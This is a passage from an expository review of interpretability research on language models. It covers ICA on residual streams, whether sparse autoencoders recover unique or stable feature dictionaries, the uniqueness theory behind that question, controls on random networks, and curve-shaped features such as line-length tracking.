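On present evidence, the statistics of color favor both sets of axes, but by different criteria. The cone-opponent axes separate the directions of high and low variance, while the six hue directions describe each color with little total activity. These statistics are compatible with a visual system that uses the cone-opponent axes in the LGN and the hue directions later, but recordings so far support only the claim about the LGN.

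### Independent components in language models

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) collected a million residual-stream vectors from each layer of three small language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They divided each vector by its length so that a few very long ones wouldn't dominate. They then whitened the vectors and searched for the rotation that made the coordinates least Gaussian.

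The directions ICA found were much less Gaussian than random ones, and many were readable, responding to features such as particular word forms, phrase templates or kinds of context. When only a few coordinates were used to predict a property of the text, ICA consistently beat PCA and did about as well as publicly available sparse autoencoders. For these models, heavy tails are a better guide to readable directions than high variance, even though ICA and PCA coordinates are equally uncorrelated after whitening.

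Part of this advantage may come from how people read directions. Liu and Han found that less Gaussian directions tended to need less surrounding text to become active. Such directions are easier to explain from a few examples, but they need not be the ones the model relies on most. Liu and Han also found that editing a few ICA directions changed targeted properties more selectively than editing the same number of autoencoder directions. This is some evidence that the ICA directions have separate effects, though the study measured those effects with linear probes rather than through the model's own answers.

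The axes were also sometimes hard to find. On unmodified activations, the standard ICA procedure converged in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Normalizing the vectors and accepting layers in which at least 95 percent of the components had converged raised this number to 10. Like any basis, ICA also provides too few directions if the model stores features in superposition.

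## Whether sparse autoencoders find a unique dictionary

Unlike ICA, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can return more directions than a layer has dimensions, and their supporters hope that these directions are the network's own units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They conclude that SAEs don't find such a set, but a theory from October 2026 gives conditions under which SAEs should.

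### How an SAE builds a dictionary

An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* multiplies the activation vector **x** by a matrix *E*, adds a bias **b**, and applies a sparsity rule σ that sets most of the results to zero. The *decoder* adds up the directions of the units that are still active, each multiplied by its weight, and adds a second bias **c**:

**z** = σ(*E***x** + **b**)  
**x̂** = *D***z** + **c**

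The columns of *D* are the dictionary's directions, usually fixed at length 1, and **x̂** is the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases by gradient descent to lower

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ*S*(**z**)

where *S* is a penalty on activity. The older rule is ReLU with the sum of the weights as the penalty, as in the sparse-coding model of color. That penalty also shrinks weights that should be large, so newer designs control the number of active units more directly. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and needs no penalty. BatchTopK keeps the largest values in a whole batch, which lets some inputs use more units than others, and JumpReLU gives each unit its own threshold. Many SAEs also have an extra loss term that trains units that have stopped becoming active.

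The color model searched for the best weights for every color, but an SAE's encoder calculates them in one step. This makes SAEs fast enough for billions of tokens, at some cost in accuracy. Suppose the dictionary for a plane again contains east, north and northeast, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and the input is (2, 1):

| | East | North | Northeast | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
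| Encoder's values | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | |
| TopK with *k* = 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.12 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| TopK with *k* = 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.12 | (3.5, 1.5) |
| Weights that rebuild the input | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | (2, 1) |

The result is worse with two active units than with one, because the encoder counts the overlap between east and northeast twice. Training can reduce this error by making the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's directions, but one weighted sum per unit can't correct for every combination of active units.

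### When the best dictionary is unique

We can call an SAE's directions the network's units only if one dictionary is better than all others, training finds it, and the network uses that dictionary's directions. Mathematicians studied the uniqueness of sparse descriptions long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the classical conditions for uniqueness. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that can add up to zero with nonzero weights. If the spark is greater than 2*m*, no vector can be written in two different ways as a weighted sum of *m* or fewer directions. Otherwise, subtracting one sum from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2*m* directions that equals zero, so the spark would be at most 2*m*. For example, east, north and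 northeast have a spark of 3, because no two of them cancel but east plus north minus 1.41 times northeast is zero. Sums that use one of these directions are therefore unique, but those that use two are not. Two steps east plus one step north leads to the same place as one step east plus 1.41 steps northeast.

Calculating the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, so researchers often use its *mutual coherence* μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. Descriptions with *m* directions are unique if μ(2*m* − 1) < 1. Any 16,384 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small have a coherence of at least 0.035, so this condition can't guarantee uniqueness for more than 14 active directions, and SAEs often use 64. Descriptions with more active directions may still be unique, but proving it requires another argument.

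These conditions concern the weights when we already know the dictionary. To recover the dictionary too, we need data in which the features vary enough. Suppose fur is the direction (1, 0), whiskers are (0, 1), and the two always occur together, each with a strength between 1 and 2. A rival dictionary with the directions (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89) rebuilds every such input exactly:

| Activation vector | Fur and whiskers | Rival directions |
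|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| (2, 1) | 2, 1 | 2.24, 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2, 2 | 1.49, 1.49 |
| (1, 0), fur alone | 1, 0 | 1.49, −0.75 |

The rival dictionary even represents (2, 1) with a single direction, so a sparsity rule would favor it. Only an animal with fur and no whiskers would rule it out, because representing that animal would require a negative weight. The fur and whisker directions are perpendicular, so their coherence is zero and the problem comes entirely from the data.

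### What changes with a new random seed

Even if one dictionary is best, training may not reach it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 units each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the units of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, each time maximizing the average cosine similarity. They counted a unit as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

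By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their units. SAEs with 131,072 units on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, is well above chance. If we compared a direction with 32,768 random ones in 768 dimensions, the closest would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the units in one SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

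Many unmatched units were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description could be used to predict accurately which texts would activate it. Its partner in the other SAE, with a cosine of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. Someone reading only one of these dictionaries could not tell that the unit depended on the seed.

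SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can stop.

Training SAEs on more data makes their dictionaries more similar, but slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) proves that SAEs trained on different amounts of data approach the same dictionary if they have the same objective, the data represent the population well enough, training reaches the lowest loss, and only one dictionary achieves that loss. Extra data mainly makes the sample more representative. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2 percent of its units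 strictly matched units in the other. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well with too little data to find a stable dictionary. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) recommends that researchers report agreement between seeds along with reconstruction error.

### Unstable directions in a shared subspace

A unit that fails to reappear may be noise, or the two SAEs may use different axes for the same part of the space. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for evidence of the second explanation by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions and used the same cutoff of 0.7. About 52 percent of the directions reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent.

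Removing stable units harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable units. The larger number was meant to compensate for how rarely unstable units were active. Unstable units also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable units.

As a group, however, the unstable directions were reproducible. The subspace that best captured them in one SAE also captured the unstable directions in other SAEs well. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are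 linearly dependent, so the spark of these features is at most 3, and each SAE could use different directions to represent the plane. Color matching likewise did not determine the cone axes.

The picture is less clear in GPT-2 than in the artificial case. GPT-2's unstable directions have an effective dimension of 450 to 500, out of 768, so they share a subspace much larger than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable unit arises in this way.

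### What larger dictionaries add and combine

Researchers also choose the number of units, and the units an SAE finds depend on that choice. In a larger SAE, one broad unit may *split* into several narrower ones. For example, a unit for text in the base64 encoding split into units for letters, digits and encoded text.

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 units, by *stitching*, which means inserting a unit from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the unit carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched version counts it twice. The comparison showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 units in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase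 "make sure", and the nearest units in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

Larger dictionaries also combined features. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. Six units are enough, but a dictionary of nine can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square". If blue and square are perpendicular and both have strength 1, separate units need a total weight of 2, while a combined unit needs 1.41. Both a penalty on weights and a limit on active units favor the combination, although it adds no information.

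Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a unit for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original unit from five options 73 percent of the time.

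The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Breaking a direction into parts also doesn't show that the network does so. We can describe northeast as north plus east, but a later layer might still read northeast on its own. The results are stronger evidence against uniqueness, because the rule for choosing a dictionary gives different units at different dictionary sizes.

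### Tests with a known answer

With artificial data, we can compare a learned dictionary to the true one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. These directions have a spark of 101, far above the 40 needed, so exact descriptions with 20 directions are unique.

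When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them, so the correct dictionary could be recovered from the data. A BatchTopK SAE trained on the same data recovered only 3 features, though it explained about two thirds of the variance. In a more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four types of SAE explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common.

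Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because two runs can be biased toward the same wrong answer. In Wang and colleagues' artificial data, ordinary SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 to each other but only 0.48 to the true dictionary.

### Attempts to make the answer unique

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) want two runs to learn the same directions and also activate the same units for the same input. They prove that learning the same directions doesn't guarantee activating the same units, and the two descriptions of (2, 1) are a small example. They also give conditions under which both the directions and the weights are nearly unique. The reconstruction must be accurate, no two features can always occur together, and the directions active for any two inputs must be close enough to perpendicular that combining them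 roughly preserves lengths. This last condition is easier to check than the classical version, which covers every possible combination of directions.

They changed the TopK design in three steps and measured how much the sets of active units overlapped between runs. An overlap of 1 means that the sets were identical:

| Version | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (vision) |
|---|---|---|---|
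| Standard TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| Allow negative weights | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| Also penalize overlapping directions | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| Also calculate weights in five steps | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

The complete method was almost perfectly stable on artificial data but less stable than the standard design on both real networks. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck. Another explanation may be that real activations, unlike the artificial ones, aren't sums of a few fixed directions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

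As in the color model, allowing negative weights also changes what counts as a unit. A dictionary may therefore be more stable because its units are defined differently.

Wang and colleagues instead force the units into a fixed order. During training, they repeatedly reconstruct the activations from only the first few units, so the earliest units have to represent the features that most improve the reconstruction. They prove that the best solution recovers the true dictionary in order of frequency if the dictionary's spark is greater than 2*m* and the weights are never negative. But the proof assumes conditions under which the dictionary is already unique except for order and scale, and researchers can ignore order by matching units between dictionaries.

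In practice, the ordering still raised similarity to the true dictionary from 0.48 to 0.81 on artificial data. On Gemma 2 2B, it made the earliest units more stable, but agreement over the whole dictionary of 4,096 units was lower than for Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design that orders units only in groups.

### The atomic theory

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a network has a true dictionary of *M* members, which they call atoms. They also assume that every activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most *K* atoms, with no negative weights, and that no combination of up to 2*K* atoms comes close to canceling out. The last assumption is a stricter form of the spark condition.

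Their uniqueness theorem also requires the data to be *rich*. For every set of *K* atoms, the inputs described by those atoms must have strengths that vary freely enough not to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. Under these assumptions, consider any other dictionary that meets the same condition on canceling and describes every activation exactly. It must be identical to the atoms, apart from order, if one of these is true:

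- It has *M* directions and uses at most *K* at a time.
- It uses fewer than *K* at a time.
- It has fewer than *M* directions and uses fewer than 2*K* at a time.

For example, suppose there are 100,000 atoms and inputs require up to 50 of them at a time. Any exact dictionary of this kind then requires at least 50 directions for some input, and one with only 99,999 directions requires at least 100 for some input. Peng and colleagues verified their theoretical results in the proof-checking language Lean.

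The theorem also shows that the "blue square" example depends on every blue thing being equally blue and every square being equally square, so that one combined unit works for all blue squares. If the strengths vary independently, an input with blue at 1 and square at 2 doesn't lie on the combined direction, so it needs another unit.

A second theorem, the *recovery principle*, covers real SAEs, which are too small to hold every atom and never fit exactly. Under this theorem, a well-trained dictionary of size *m* contains a close match for every atom that is common enough compared with all the atoms beyond the *m* most common. The proof first shows that the dictionary recovers the subspaces spanned by sets of atoms, then finds single atoms where those subspaces intersect. Wandell and colleagues used such an intersection to find the M cone's axis. The theorem also requires that no atom always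 occurs with another. If fur always came with whiskers, every subspace containing one would contain the other, and no intersection could separate them.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of *m*, so a dictionary 256 times larger guarantees only 16 times as many.

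### Testing the atomic theory

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions and test them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units, doubling the size each time:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many directions in a small SAE reappear in every larger one | 73 percent (Gemini) and 69 percent (Nemotron) of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 units had matches in all five larger sizes |
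| SAEs trained on different texts share directions | Pairs of SAEs shared 26 to 59 percent; principal components mostly shared none and at most 15 percent |
| Large enough SAEs recover both broad features and their narrower parts | For word prefixes, places and species, average recovery was best at 65,536 or 131,072 units |

The third prediction is the most surprising, because feature splitting had suggested that larger SAEs only become more specific. In Gemini, a unit for the prefix "a" responded to most of its two-letter versions in a small SAE, lost many of them at a middle size, and regained them in the largest:

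| Units in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The explanation is that small dictionaries store mixtures of atoms. At 2,048 units, the direction for "ab" was mostly the largest SAE's "ab" direction plus some of its "a" direction, so the general "a" unit no longer had to respond. This is plausible, but it assumes that the largest SAE's directions are atoms and not mixtures themselves.

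The largest SAEs were also allowed more active units. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs just as many, the "a" unit was no longer temporarily lost, which suggests that too strict a limit on active units had caused the splitting. This might also explain Leask and colleagues' composite units, since their SAEs all averaged about 35 to 44 active units even though the largest dictionary was 128 times the size of the smallest.

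However, Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active units lowered agreement between seeds. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the share of unstable units rose from 5 to 12 percent as *k* increased from 32 to 80. Proponents of the atomic theory need to explain why a change that reduces splitting should make the dictionary depend more on its starting point.

The richness assumption is also hard to satisfy. A text about dogs is always about animals, so "dog" never occurs without "animal". We can then subtract part of the animal direction from the dog direction and compensate with a larger weight on "animal", as long as the weights stay positive. The rebuilt vector and the inputs that activate each unit stay the same. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and for such hierarchies their theorem guarantees only that the units activate on the right inputs. It doesn't determine the units'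 directions, which researchers need for steering.

The tests are encouraging because they could have failed, but principal components are an easy baseline to beat. When two components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate them freely within the plane they span. The evidence also comes from only two embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test. Their results are compatible with the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose found in language models, because that study used different activations and a stricter matching rule.

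### Controls on random networks

A dictionary might be stable and readable because of the text rather than anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote a description of each SAE unit and then used it to predict where the unit would be active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance when every occurrence of a word got a new random vector.

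The random network is the same kind of control as the identity network in the hue cancellation simulations. It still gives each word a consistent vector, and each word is rare, so an SAE can find units for single words. A high readability score alone is therefore not evidence that training produced a feature. However, units in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words than those in random networks, which still responded to only one or a few.

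Stability distinguishes trained models from random ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable units disappeared, although the descriptions could still score well. The atomic theory's predictions need the same control, because testing them on an untrained embedding model would show how much of the overlap comes from the texts.

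Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the network. In one version, they required each decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Across their comparisons on real language models, SAEs with restricted parts came close to fully trained ones:

| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
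| Readability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept with few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The editing result is the most troubling because researchers often use interventions to confirm that a direction is real. However, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start isn't entirely random, since it can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to the start. Two such units with different starting points would have a cosine of only about 0.36 with each other, so units that pass these benchmarks would fail a comparison between seeds.

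### Features that lie on a curve

Some properties vary continuously, and a network may not represent them along a single direction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model must track how many characters the current line contains. A linear probe could predict this count very accurately, which might suggest that the model represents it along a single direction.

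But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of its variance. Nearby counts had similar vectors, while the vectors for counts further apart could point in partly opposite directions. A straight line would have to be very long to separate 150 values as well, and giving each value its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

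Their dictionary came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, and covered this curve with ten units. Each responded to a range of counts, and usually two or three were active at once. Similarly, the six-vector color model describes a color between yellow and green with two neighboring vectors. Replacing the activation's position in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line. That is good evidence that the model uses the subspace, but it doesn't single out the ten directions within it.

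If a curve is a perfectly even circle, sparsity can't single out any directions either, because turning the whole dictionary by 10 degrees would leave the average error and activity unchanged. Natural colors avoid this problem because some hues have heavier tails than others. Character counts start at the beginning of the line, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this anchors the units. They found that dictionaries of different sizes covered the curve in very similar ways, which they describe as "in some sense canonical". Some units did split, with one responding more on long lines and another responding more near the end of the line.

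Curved features are compatible with the atomic theory. Peng and colleagues show that atoms can produce a curve if neighboring ones tend to be active together, and they found small groups of units that trace curves for dates and for colors written as hex codes. The ten units and the curve can describe the same activations, but the curve sometimes gives a simpler description of the computation. To detect the end of a line, attention heads in Haiku rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for the line width. Describing this with separate units requires many pairwise interactions.

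### What could serve as outside evidence

Most of the evidence for sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries comes from other SAEs trained in similar ways, whereas the cone axes had independent support from experiments with color-blind observers.

Agreement between different networks is a step in this direction. Peng and colleagues compared their largest SAEs for Gemini and Nemotron, which have 131,072 units each, and found about 11,000 units whose activity correlated at 0.7 or more across the two networks. The networks have different weights and coordinates, so the match can't come from a shared basis. It could still come from the texts, which both networks represent in detail whether or not they use these units separately.

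The network's weights could provide stronger evidence. If particular neurons or attention heads respond to one dictionary direction but not to its neighbors, the network processes that direction separately. This kind of evidence already supports the transcoder units that copy single neurons and the J-lens vectors that attention heads copy better than rotated versions of them. A convincing test would also include other dictionaries that fit equally well.

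The closest equivalent to a color-blind observer would be a network that never learned one feature. Researchers could train two copies of a model from the same starting weights, leaving all chess out of one copy's training data, then fit dictionaries to both on the same texts, including some about chess. If the dictionary contains the network's units, the directions for chess should be missing from one copy and the other directions should barely move. If sparsity only divides up the space in a convenient way, many unrelated directions might also move. Several pairs trained on identical data would show how much the directions move by chance.
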